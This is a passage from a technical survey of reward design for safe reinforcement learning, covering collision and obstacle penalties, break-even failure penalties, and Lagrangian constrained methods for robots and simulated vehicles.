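A robot on a collision course earns −0.25 when the collision is 2 seconds away, −0.7 at 1 second and −12 at a tenth of a second. The term in the first row discourages stopping. If the desired speed is 1.5 metres per second, a robot that stands still at a safe spot earns −1.2, which is worse than the −0.7 for driving on towards a collision 1 second away. Turning by 30 degrees at full speed earns about −0.5, so steering around is the least penalised way to avoid a collision when there is room. Han and colleagues recommend larger weights on collision time for crowded scenes.

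*DRL-VO* (2023) uses velocity obstacles to choose a heading that leads towards the goal without a collision, then rewards the robot for steering that way. It calls the usual distance penalty passive because that penalty depends only on where obstacles are, not where they are going.

Both methods need the position and velocity of every obstacle, which a robot in a dense crowd often can't measure because people block its view. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, trained a neural network to predict the range of safe speeds in each direction from five successive laser scans. Their four-legged robot loses reward in proportion to how far its speed falls outside the range for its current direction. The range usually starts at zero, so the robot loses no reward for standing still. If something is about to hit the robot, the range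 starts higher, and the robot loses reward for not getting out of the way. A distance penalty can't distinguish these two cases until after the obstacle has moved.

In a simulated square with 20 pedestrians, 24% of the speed range that the network predicted to be safe was unsafe. This is one reason Wu and colleagues used the prediction as a reward and an input instead of as a strict rule.

### Time to collision on the road

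Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, used time to collision in a simulated three-lane highway. An action counts as safe if

gap − T × closing speed > minimum gap

The car must be more than T seconds away from reaching the minimum gap. The minimum gap is essential because a car following 2 metres behind another at the same speed has a closing speed of zero and an infinite time to collision, yet it will crash if the car in front brakes hard.

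The rule acts as a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with braking or holding speed, depending on the time left. A neural network also predicts the next few states, and the agent receives a large penalty if any of them breaks the rule. This penalty warns the agent before the filter has to act. Over 3,000 test runs, cars with the prediction module had clearly fewer collisions than cars with the filter alone, and both had more collisions in heavier traffic. The comparison tests the whole module, so it doesn't show whether time to collision works better than a simple gap.

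Their ordinary reward also penalises following too closely, but the penalty has an odd shape for a safety term. It follows a bell curve, so it never exceeds 1. With a safe distance of 20 metres, the penalty is 0.39 at a gap of 10 metres and 0.86 at contact. Once the gap is below 10 metres, each metre closer adds less to the penalty than the one before.

### The shape of an obstacle penalty

Most designers want a penalty that grows faster as the obstacle gets closer. The following table compares three common penalty shapes for a safety margin of 10 cm, each scaled to equal 1 at 5 cm. The hyperbolic penalty is proportional to 1/(distance + 1 cm), and the barrier penalty is proportional to the logarithm of 10 cm/distance.

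| Distance | Linear | Hyperbolic | Logarithmic barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside 10 cm | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 cm | 1.8 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1 mm | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Contact | 2 | 6 | Infinite |

A linear penalty rises by the same amount for each centimetre of approach, including the last one before contact. The barrier penalty becomes infinite at contact, which causes the same problem as Plessen's infinite crash penalty, so in practice designers cap it. The hyperbolic penalty needs no separate cap because the constant added to the distance already limits it.

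In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) chose the hyperbolic form for a robot arm working among moving objects because it rises more steeply near contact than a linear one. They didn't train an arm with a linear penalty for comparison. Their penalty is zero outside the margin, so it jumps at the boundary, as in the table. The jump gives the arm a reason to stay out of the margin entirely, but the penalty gives no signal as the arm approaches it.

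The scale of a distance penalty and the point it is measured from matter as much as its shape. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), which trains a navigation model, also uses a hyperbolic penalty, equal to 0.001 divided by the distance and capped at 0.02 per step. The collision penalty is 200, equal to 10,000 steps at the cap. The paper measures distance to the obstacle's centre, so the penalty reaches its cap only within 5 centimetres of the centre, which is inside most obstacles. A robot touching a pillar with a radius of half a metre receives a penalty of just 0.002 per step, and the penalty at the surface is even smaller for wider obstacles.

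Piecewise penalties can also fail where the pieces meet. In the formula Feng and colleagues print for their robotic sharks, the boundary penalty rises to 12 as a shark nears the 2-metre mark, then drops to 1 when it crosses, although they describe the penalty as growing steadily. If the code matched the printed formula, a shark near the mark could reduce its penalty by crossing it.

All these penalties depend only on distance, and the agent incurs them once per step. A robot that passes a pillar at twice the speed spends half as many steps near it and loses half as much reward, which gives it an incentive to hurry past. Multiplying the penalty by the robot's speed removes this incentive, because the total then depends on the route and not on the speed. Multiplying by the square of the speed gives slower passes a smaller total penalty.

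Haque and colleagues also reward direction. The gradient of the distance to the nearest obstacle points in the direction in which clearance grows fastest. Their agent adjusts points along the arm's planned movement. Its reward is the cosine of the angle between each adjustment and the gradient at that point, averaged over the points and weighted by 0.2. An adjustment directly away from the obstacle earns the maximum.

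Because a cosine ignores length, a small adjustment earns as much reward as a large one. An agent could in principle move away in ten small steps, earning the maximum each time, then return in one large step that loses only as much as one small step earned. Their episodes have only three adjustments each, which leaves little room for this. In a long episode, a designer should multiply the cosine by the step length, so that the term rewards progress away from the obstacle.

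### Which signals leave the best policy alone

Rewarding the agent for the change in a signal from one state to the next preserves the best policy if the reward has the form required for potential-based shaping, but rewarding it for the signal's value at every step generally does not.

| Reward | Potential | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in straight-line or path distance | −k × distance | None in the exact form |
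| Velocity towards the goal | Approximately the same | Small, because it leaves out the discount factor |
| Improvement in bearing | −k × angle to the goal | None in the exact form |
| Facing the goal, moving or turning | None | Favours more time spent doing so |
| Nearness to an obstacle | None | Favours wider or quicker passes |
| Excess speed, short time to collision, velocity inside a velocity obstacle | None | Favours gentler approaches, if the weight is high enough |
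| Capture bonus that falls with closing speed | None | Favours gentler contact |

Hamilton and colleagues base the reward on the change in an exponential function of the spacecraft's distance from the target, which is potential-based shaping without the discount factor. This gives the spacecraft about 2.6 times as much reward for a metre of progress near the target as it does at 150 metres.

The approach reward of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compares the current distance on each step with a running average of earlier distances. This difference always works out to five times the drop in the running average, so the reward is an ordinary progress reward measured on the average. Without discounting, the agent can't collect it repeatedly by going back and forth.

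Velocity is part of a vehicle's state, so a designer could also base a potential on excess speed or time to collision. Like Hao's penalty for passing close to a pillar, this potential might help the agent learn but couldn't make its best policy safer.

### Removing a term and counting collisions

Wu and colleagues ran the most informative test of a motion signal. They trained their robot with the predicted safe speeds as a reward, as an input to the policy, as both, or as neither. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, then the percentage that ran out of time:

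| Environment | Neither | Reward only | Input only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training arena | 35.3 / 0.9 | 27.2 / 11.6 | 30.6 / 0.7 | 18.9 / 2.7 |
| Forest | 16.3 / 0.1 | 5.3 / 0.2 | 15.6 / 0.3 | 5.4 / 0.1 |
| Office | 42.8 / 0.6 | 16.7 / 46.7 | 27.2 / 0.6 | 14.9 / 4.0 |
| Crowded square | 32.8 / 0.6 | 30.2 / 4.4 | 28.1 / 0.4 | 15.7 / 0.7 |
| Slow pedestrians | 9.9 / 0.4 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 9.6 / 0.3 | 6.1 / 1.7 |

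The reward lowered collisions in every environment, but without the matching input it also made the robot freeze. In the office, it cut collisions by more than half, but the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from under 1% to 47%, so the robot reached its goal less often than it did without the reward. A robot that loses reward for unsafe speeds but can't detect which speeds are unsafe can reduce that loss by moving cautiously. Adding the input removed most of the freezing.

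The office figures for the full system look better than its average over eight training runs, which was a collision rate of 23.6% with a standard deviation of 6.9. Its advantage over the input-only version in the office is therefore uncertain. In the crowded square, the eight runs averaged 16.6%, still far below 28.1%. Wu and colleagues also raised the weight on fast movement when they added the safety reward, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that reward.

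Han and colleagues replaced their velocity-obstacle reward with a distance-based one and kept the inputs. With eight robots, success fell from 100% to 93% when the robots swapped places across a circle, as in training, from 100% to 71% with random starts and goals, and from 89% to 58% in a corridor. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the distance reward and inputs that describe velocity obstacles. Success here means neither colliding nor getting stuck, so the drop doesn't measure safety alone. When they also replaced the inputs with plain positions and velocities, success in the corridor fell further, to 29%.

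*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) also found that inputs mattered more than shaping in its crowd simulation. At the crowd sizes used in training, adding terms to a reward that already included a collision penalty brought limited and sometimes mixed gains, but sorting the pedestrians by distance in the robot's input was necessary for stable learning. *HiCrowd* (2026) found that a reward for moving with the crowd sped up learning, though robots trained without it eventually learned to move with the crowd too.

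Obstacle-avoidance rewards seem to matter most where space is tight. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), drones trained without this reward succeeded in 96% of simple scenes but only 86% of dense ones. Their success rate in simple scenes stayed high because they were still penalized for collisions.

Haque and colleagues counted collisions in 100 simulated runs of each task. Removing the hyperbolic penalty and the gradient reward together raised the collision rate from 5% to 12% when the arm pushed a moving cube, and from 1% to 7% when it lifted a bar off a conveyor. The success rate fell by 10 and 8 percentage points, respectively. With so few runs, either difference in collisions could be partly due to chance, and because both terms were removed at once, the results don't show which of them helped. A method from earlier work had the lowest collision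 rate in the cube task, 3%, but it had learned to avoid collisions by staying away from the cube and succeeded in only 5% of runs.

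## How large the penalty for failure must be

An agent will risk failure despite the penalty whenever the other rewards make the risk worthwhile. The penalty needed to prevent this depends on the goal reward, the per-step rewards, the discount factor and the chance of failure, so a penalty of 100 can be large enough in one task and too small in another.

### The break-even penalty

In the running example, the robot can take a direct route, which reaches the goal in 10 steps but has a 1% chance of a crash on step 5, or a safe detour, which takes 14 steps. The goal reward is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Arriving four steps earlier raises the discounted goal reward by 10 × (0.99⁹ − 0.99¹³), or about 0.36.

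A crash costs the robot the penalty p. It also costs the goal reward the robot would have collected five steps later, which at that moment is worth 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5. A loss on step 5 has a weight of 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so the two routes are equally good when

0.01 × 0.961 × (p + 9.5) = 0.36

This gives a penalty of about 28. Any larger penalty makes the detour the best policy. The same calculation shows how other design choices move the threshold:

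| Reward design | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| Original | 28 |
| Goal reward of 20 instead of 10 | 56 |
| Step cost of 0.1 | 66 |
| Potential-based shaping, zero potential at every ending | 28 |
| Φ = 10 − distance, left in place at every ending | 61 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | None needed |

The penalty must be much larger than the step cost because the robot takes the extra steps on every trip but crashes on only one trip in a hundred. A step cost of 0.1 adds up to only 1.4 over the whole detour, compared with a penalty of 28. Potential-based shaping does not change the threshold penalty, as its theorem implies, but leaving the potential nonzero at terminal states more than doubles the threshold.

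Some designs can use a tiny penalty because failure also forfeits future reward, the 9.5 in the equation. Corsi and colleagues' cave vehicle lost only 0.01 for a collision, but a collision also ended its chance of a 500 reward for reaching the goal. When the expected future reward is negative, ending the episode benefits the agent, as with the spacecraft that gained by crashing early.

### Formulas for tasks without chance events

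A designer rarely knows every route and its risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that requires much less information. The designer specifies which states count as failures. Some other states are irrecoverable, meaning that failure follows whatever the agent does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. The derivation assumes that failure comes at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state, and that actions have predictable results.

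In their formulation, an agent that fails stays in the failed state and loses C on every step from then on. An unsafe action can earn at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid failure forever, earning at least the lowest reward, r_min, on each step. The safe action is therefore better if

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ)

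which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The recurring loss is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this penalty is about 11 for H = 10 and 173 for H = 100. Each figure is the reward the agent could earn in its last H steps, divided by γᴴ to offset the discounting of the delayed penalty.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reached a similar threshold for a penalty paid once. They also assume predictable dynamics and a limit T on the number of steps between losing control and failing. Any penalty above the following value is enough:

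p* = [R_U(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min]/γᵀ

Here R_U is the highest reward for a step taken when failure is already unavoidable. R_leave is the highest reward for an action after which failure can't be avoided, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action after which failure can still be avoided. V_min is the lowest return, across all recoverable states, that an agent gets when it acts as well as possible while staying safe.

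The theorem covers task performance as well as safety. Above the threshold, the best policies for the penalised reward are also the best among all policies that never fail, and raising the penalty further doesn't change them. In principle, a designer who doesn't know the threshold can choose a huge penalty.

The two formulas give similar answers, and both show how much step costs matter:

| Reward per step | Steps to failure | Thomas and colleagues, as one payment | Massiani and colleagues |
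|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 173 | 177 |
| −1 to 0 | 10 | 111 | 112 |
| −1 to 0 | 100 | 273 | 276 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward raises the required penalty by about 100, because staying safe forever may now give the agent a return of −100. Adding a constant "alive bonus" for each step, as some standard walking tasks do, lowers the required penalty. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their test tasks so that the task reward wouldn't already encourage the robots to stay upright.

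The number of steps to failure depends on how often the agent acts. If a car needs 4 seconds to stop and chooses an action 10 times a second, failure can be up to 40 steps away. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of about 49. At 100 actions a second, failure can be up to 400 steps away, and the penalty rises to about 5,500. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 reduces the penalty to about 490. This is still ten times 49 because the car collects ten times as many rewards in the same 4 seconds.

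Thomas and colleagues turned their result into an algorithm that learns to predict the next 10 steps and recalculates the penalty C as new rewards come in. In simulated walking and running tasks, it earned about as much reward as several existing safe-learning methods, with far fewer safety violations. Those methods don't use a predictive model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

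### How per-step rewards move the threshold

A small example from Massiani and colleagues shows why neither short-sighted nor far-sighted agents can always be deterred with a smaller penalty. A robot stands at the edge of a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per second until it has crossed to the far end, which takes 5 seconds. If it drives off the edge instead, it gains 1 during a one-second fall and then breaks. Without discounting, the penalty must exceed 6, which is the 5 lost by crossing plus the 1 gained by falling.

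The formula discounts rewards by a time constant, so a reward one time constant away counts for 37% of its value. A time constant of 1.5 seconds lowers the threshold to about 4.2, because the later part of the crossing counts for less. A time constant of 0.2 seconds raises it to about 59, because a penalty a full second away barely counts.

They also simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was for holding the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. Satellites passing through the zone too fast to recover also earned this reward, which is the weakness of distance rewards described in the previous section. A third reward, which penalised high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136 because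 it made some safe states less valuable than states in which failure was certain. The low discount factor inflates these numbers, since a penalty eight steps away is discounted to less than 2% of its value.

When one unsafe event leads to another, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one. For the car, this means applying the penalty as soon as it is going too fast to stop in time, instead of waiting for the impact. The penalty can then be much smaller because there is no delay to compensate for.

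These guarantees apply to an exactly optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether the guarantees hold when a neural network approximates the value function. They also point out that smooth models of motion often violate the assumption about time to failure, because an agent just beyond the point of no return may be able to delay failure indefinitely.

### Why chance raises the threshold

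Neither formula covers the running example, because the crash on the direct route happens by chance. With a goal reward of 10 and failure one step after the unsafe action, Thomas and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of about 10. The robot would still take the direct route, because the penalty must be 28 for it to prefer the detour. The formula assumes that an unsafe action always leads to failure, but the robot crashes on only one in a hundred trips along that route.

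The rarer the crash, the larger the penalty has to be:

| Chance of a crash on the direct route | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | None needed |
| 1% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 365 |
| 0.01% | 3,738 |

At a 10% chance of a crash, the risk of losing the goal reward is enough to deter the robot from the direct route. At lower probabilities, the time saved is still worth about 0.36, but the expected penalty shrinks with the probability, so no finite penalty deters the robot in every case. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, the robot switches to the direct route once the chance of a crash falls below about one in 2,700. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a crash does. If a crash might dent the robot's casing, a penalty of 3,738 would be far too large, because it would make one dent count as much as 374 successful trips.

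*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works for any task rewards within a known range. It counts a policy as safe if the policy minimizes the probability of failure, which may still be above zero. The paper bounds the penalty using two properties of the environment. The diameter D is roughly the longest expected length of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. The controllability C (unrelated to the recurring loss above) is the smallest non-zero difference that the choice of policy can make to the probability of failure.

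A simple argument shows how the two combine. Over an episode, a riskier policy can gain at most about D × (r_max − r_min) in task reward, if the range of rewards includes zero. It also raises the chance of failure by at least C. A penalty is therefore large enough if it exceeds

(r_max − r_min) × D/C

If the robot's two routes were the only policies, D would be 14 and C would be 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 10, the formula gives a penalty of 14,000, which is 500 times the break-even value. Most of that gap exists because the penalty must be large enough for every possible task, including one that gives a reward of 10 on each step of the direct route and nothing on the detour. That task alone would need a penalty of nearly 10,000. Discounting accounts for little of the gap.

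Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that calculating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. In their experiments, they estimated a penalty from the agent's value estimates. On a grid with a pool of lava, the agent learned a short path past the lava when the chance of slipping was low and a longer path when it was higher.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the method, which is simpler still. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This adds no settings to tune, and agents trained this way learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. But the rule has no explicit term for the probability of failure. In the running example, if the estimates start at zero and rise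 to 10, the penalty is 10 and the robot keeps taking the direct route. It would avoid that route only if early training pushed some estimates well below zero.

A fixed penalty is also a poor way to permit a small amount of risk. Under the earlier limit of one crash in a thousand trips, the robot should take the direct route one time in ten. But it always takes that route if the penalty is below the break-even value of about 28, and never does if the penalty is above it. At the break-even value, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the reward doesn't favour one in ten. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a non-zero risk. Algorithms that adjust the penalty during training, which the next section covers, also face this problem.

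### When the penalty is too large

The theorem that larger penalties do no harm describes the best policy. An agent still has to find that policy, and a large penalty can stop it from trying. Suppose that early in training, every attempt by the robot ends either at the goal or in a crash. Ignoring discounting, an attempt with success probability s has an expected return of 10s − p(1 − s), while standing still earns nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if

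s > p/(p + 10)

With a penalty of 28, the robot must succeed on 74% of its attempts before trying gives a higher average reward than standing still. With a penalty of 365 it must succeed on 97%, and with 14,000, on 99.9%. An agent that learns from its average results may therefore settle on doing nothing long before it reaches the required success rate.

In 2024, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on a small chain of states with different penalties. Small penalties led to policies that failed often, and large ones increased the number of steps needed to learn. Massiani and colleagues add that very large penalties can cause numerical problems. A neural network that has to represent a loss of 14,000 may not capture the difference of 0.36 between a fast trip and a slow one.

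Collision penalties that are too large can make a robot fail its task completely. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button in several different ways, then sharply raised the collision penalties to imitate a badly tuned reward. The existing method they tested, Domino, learned policies that never touched the button, and its final returns were close to zero.

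Their own method first searched over whole movements instead of individual actions. It collected varied movements that already earned high rewards, then trained policies on a mixture of those movements and new experience. Its returns also fell under the larger penalties, but every policy still pressed the button. These policies earned much more than Domino's under the same reward, so inaction wasn't the best choice even with the penalty, and Domino had failed to find a better one.

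Braun and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem without raising the penalties. Another method, which explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters, often bumped into the box that held the button, and its final policies also tended not to touch the button. Both Domino and the noise method learned several policies at once, which makes exploration harder, so a method that learns a single policy might tolerate larger penalties. But the same mechanism applies wherever a task requires contact and that contact is easily punished.

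### Deriving the weights from the task

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, tried to replace trial and error with rules for all the main weights. Their reward has four parts: α for completing the task, a penalty λ for violating a safety constraint, a cost such as fuel or time on each step, and a guidance reward for approaching the goal. Completing the task or breaking the constraint ends the episode. Without discounting or chance events, the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the constrained task if

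- λ is larger than α;
- α is larger than the weighted total cost of completing the task safely;
- the guidance reward has a weight of zero.

The condition on α guarantees that the reward for finishing exceeds the accumulated step penalties, and the condition on λ ensures that an agent can't gain by completing the task and breaking the constraint at the same moment. In the earlier docking example, the spacecraft lost 1 per step for 100 steps but received only 50 for docking. These conditions require a docking reward above 100. Docking would then have a positive return, and crashing would be worse than docking even with the original penalty of 20. Raising the goal reward can therefore fix a problem that seems to be caused by a weak penalty.

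The guidance has to disappear because Ni and colleagues reward closeness, and the agent can keep collecting that reward without finishing. The theorem on potential-based shaping suggests that potential-based guidance could stay.

For tasks in which the agent should finish as soon as possible, they use a discount factor below 1 and require

λ > αγ^(t_c − t_max)

where t_c is the shortest possible completion time when the agent ignores the safety constraint, and t_max is the time limit. The condition makes even a penalty at the time limit outweigh a goal reward collected as early as possible.

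The designer doesn't know these quantities in advance, so Ni and colleagues estimate them by solving a series of easier problems. The agents first learn to finish quickly with no safety constraint, which gives t_c. They then learn to finish quickly under a gradually tightening constraint, and the resulting safe policy is used to estimate the cost of the task. Each stage starts from the policy learned in the previous one, which also helps with exploration because the agents already know how to complete the task when the penalty is introduced.

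The rules were tested on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without coming too close to one another. With a goal reward of 10, the rule for the fastest solution gave a penalty of about 12.5. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions, while a penalty of 125 kept collisions low but the agents failed to cover the landmarks more often and took longer. In a version where the agents had to use as few movements as possible, a penalty ten times the recommended one made them move more. These results come from three training runs per setting. The theorems don't extend to random disturbances, where rare crashes would again require much larger penalties.

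Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021), in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, went further and removed the terminal penalty from the objective. They start with a designer who has already set a limit on the probability of failure but still has to choose some reward for the failed state. Their grid example has three routes and a cost of 1 per step. The returns they report imply the crash probabilities in this table:

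| Route | Chance of a crash | Return with no penalty | With a penalty of 10 | With a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 87.5% | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Middle | 10% | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Safe | 0% | −8 | −8 | −8 |

All three routes satisfy the limit, which in this example allows a crash probability of up to 90%. Van Havermaet and colleagues want the agent to take the middle route. With no penalty for crashing, it takes the risky one because a crash ends the step costs, and with a penalty of 100 it takes the safe one. They argue that a designer would have to know the right policy in advance to choose the right penalty. The penalty need not be exact here, since any value between about 1 and 42 leads to the middle route, but finding that range still requires knowing the risk of each route.

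Their method relies entirely on the limit for safety. When an episode ends in failure, the algorithm ignores the reward for the final step. It also trains its predictions of future reward only on steps that the agent survived, so it values each state as though the episode would continue. Setting the failure reward to zero wouldn't have the same effect, as the risky route in the table shows.

They compared the method with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that enforces the same limit but keeps the failure reward in its objective. In a navigation task with a penalty of 500, CPO took a longer route than the limit required. With a penalty of 5,000, it avoided all risk and performed worse still. The new method performed equally well with both penalties. In a second layout with a failure reward of zero, CPO learned to crash much more often than the new method.

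The limits in these experiments were very loose, requiring a survival probability of only 20% in the first layout and 10% in the second, because the methods differ most visibly at those limits. Van Havermaet and colleagues suggest using the method for unavoidably dangerous jobs that replaceable machines should do instead of people. Because the objective doesn't include the penalty, the agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires.

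## Safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

A designer has to recalculate a failure penalty whenever another part of the reward changes. With a constraint, the designer sets a limit on crashes, and the learning algorithm works out the penalty needed to meet it.

### The Lagrangian method

Many of these algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats three steps:

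1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using reward − λ × cost in place of the reward.
3. Compare the average cost per episode, C, with the limit d, and change λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)).

The third step raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, and η sets how fast λ changes. If the policy that maximizes the reward already meets the limit, λ falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

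The ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* added this method to PPO and trained a simulated running robot with a limit on its average motor torque. With λ fixed at 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque and didn't move. With λ fixed at 0 or 0.00001, it moved forward with hectic steps and tumbled. When the algorithm adjusted λ itself, the robot walked well and stayed within the limit.

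The range of fixed penalty weights that work can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties on a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred very high safety costs, and with a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. The paper's algorithm, CPO, calculates a new penalty weight at each policy update.

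### Why the price oscillates

The robot with two routes shows why λ has trouble settling. Suppose the designer allows a crash on 0.5% of trips. The direct route's expected cost is higher by 0.01 and its expected return by 0.269, so the two routes are equally good when λ is 0.269/0.01, or about 27. (The break-even penalty was 28 because the reward function discounts a penalty on step 5, whereas this cost has no discount.)

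If λ starts at zero and η is 200, λ rises by 1 per round while the robot takes the direct route, because its cost is 0.005 above the limit. After 27 rounds, the detour becomes the better route. If the robot switched immediately, its cost would drop to 0.005 below the limit, λ would fall to 26, and the robot would switch back.

A real policy takes time to change. If the robot needs 20 rounds to learn the other route, λ climbs to 47 before the robot leaves the direct route, then drops to 6 before the robot returns to it. The robot spends half its training on each route, so its average crash rate meets the limit, but its final policy depends on when training stops.

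No fixed λ removes this problem. The robot's best policy under the 0.5% limit takes the direct route half the time, but with a fixed λ, as with a fixed penalty, mixing routes never scores higher than always taking the better one. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves for its own problem that some deterministic policy is optimal at any fixed λ.

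*ReLOAD* (2023) explains that extreme limits cause less trouble. If the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so λ never falls. If the limit is above any possible cost, λ drops to zero and stays there. In both cases one of the two objectives dominates, and the problem becomes an ordinary unconstrained one.

For limits in between, researchers have tried to make the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the cost, respond faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that borrows from PID controllers, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats. The method adds terms for the size of the current violation and for how quickly the violation is changing. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) instead adds a correction that acts only while the cost is above the limit, so it leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.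 The correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost, because a strong correction there would overshoot.

### The same robot under a penalty and a limit

A step cost of 0.1 makes the detour less attractive and raises the price at which the two routes are equal from about 27 to 63. Under a limit, the algorithm finds the new price without any help from the designer. Under a fixed penalty, the designer has to notice the change:

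| Design | Crash rate without step cost | Crash rate with a step cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty of 40 | 0% | 1% |
| Penalty of 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Limit of 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The figures describe the best policy for each design. With a crash penalty of 40, adding a small step cost to stop the robot from dawdling raises the crash rate from zero to 1% of trips. With the limit, the crash rate is 0.5% with or without the step cost.

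The drawback is that the robot crashes as often as the limit allows. When there is no step cost, penalties of 40 and 80 both produce a safer robot than the limit does. A constraint lets the designer control the crash rate, but it makes the robot safer only if the designer chooses a low rate.

The final λ also measures how much return the robot gives up as the limit tightens. Here λ is 27, so tightening the limit from 0.5% to 0.4% would lower the robot's best expected return by 0.001 × 27, or about 0.03. For the standard problem, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalizing the cost with the right λ gives the same best expected return as enforcing the limit directly, under a condition that requires some policy to be strictly below the limit. The detour satisfies that condition here. With λ at 27, each route is worth 8.91 after adding λ times the unused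 part of its crash budget or subtracting λ times the excess, which matches the expected return of the half-and-half policy.

### What an average limit allows

A passenger on the robot would probably object to the half-and-half policy because, on average, it exposes half of all trips to a 1% risk of an avoidable crash.

The average hides more variation between episodes when costs can accumulate within each one. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. One robot has exactly 25 in every episode, while another has none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both meet the limit, but few designers would call them equally safe.

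*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) instead requires the agent to stay safe throughout an episode with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.1, the robot with the occasional terrible episode passes and the one with 25 unsafe steps every time fails, because a chance constraint limits how often episodes go wrong, regardless of how badly. For the robot with two routes, it is no stricter than the limit on average cost, because a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, so the expected cost equals the probability of a crash. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* constrains the peak cost instead of the total.

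A stricter approach applies the limit to every decision. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train a simulated car to cross intersections without traffic lights. A neural network estimates the future cost of each action in each state, and the estimate has to stay below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.005, a rule like this would never let the robot choose the direct route, because that choice has an expected cost of 0.01 whatever the robot does on its other trips.

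The rule depends on accurate cost estimates, so Leng and colleagues train two networks and use the higher estimate, which makes underestimating a risk less likely. If an action is over the threshold, the software adjusts it in small steps until it is acceptable or the software reaches a set number of adjustments. The car can therefore still take an unsafe action. In their simulations, the car had fewer collisions than cars trained with the comparison methods.

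Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for an expected cost limit of zero when a violation would be catastrophic, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable. They consider limits on average cost suitable for costs such as wear or battery use. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. If every available policy carries some risk, no policy can meet this limit, and an algorithm can at best find the lowest achievable expected cost.

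### The Goal task in Safety Gymnasium

Researchers compare these algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that began as OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its Goal task, a robot has to reach a series of goals on a flat surface with hazardous areas. The robot earns a progress reward at each step and a bonus for each goal it reaches. Entering a hazard doesn't affect the reward but adds to a separate cost. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, the usual value. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards and stay within this limit.

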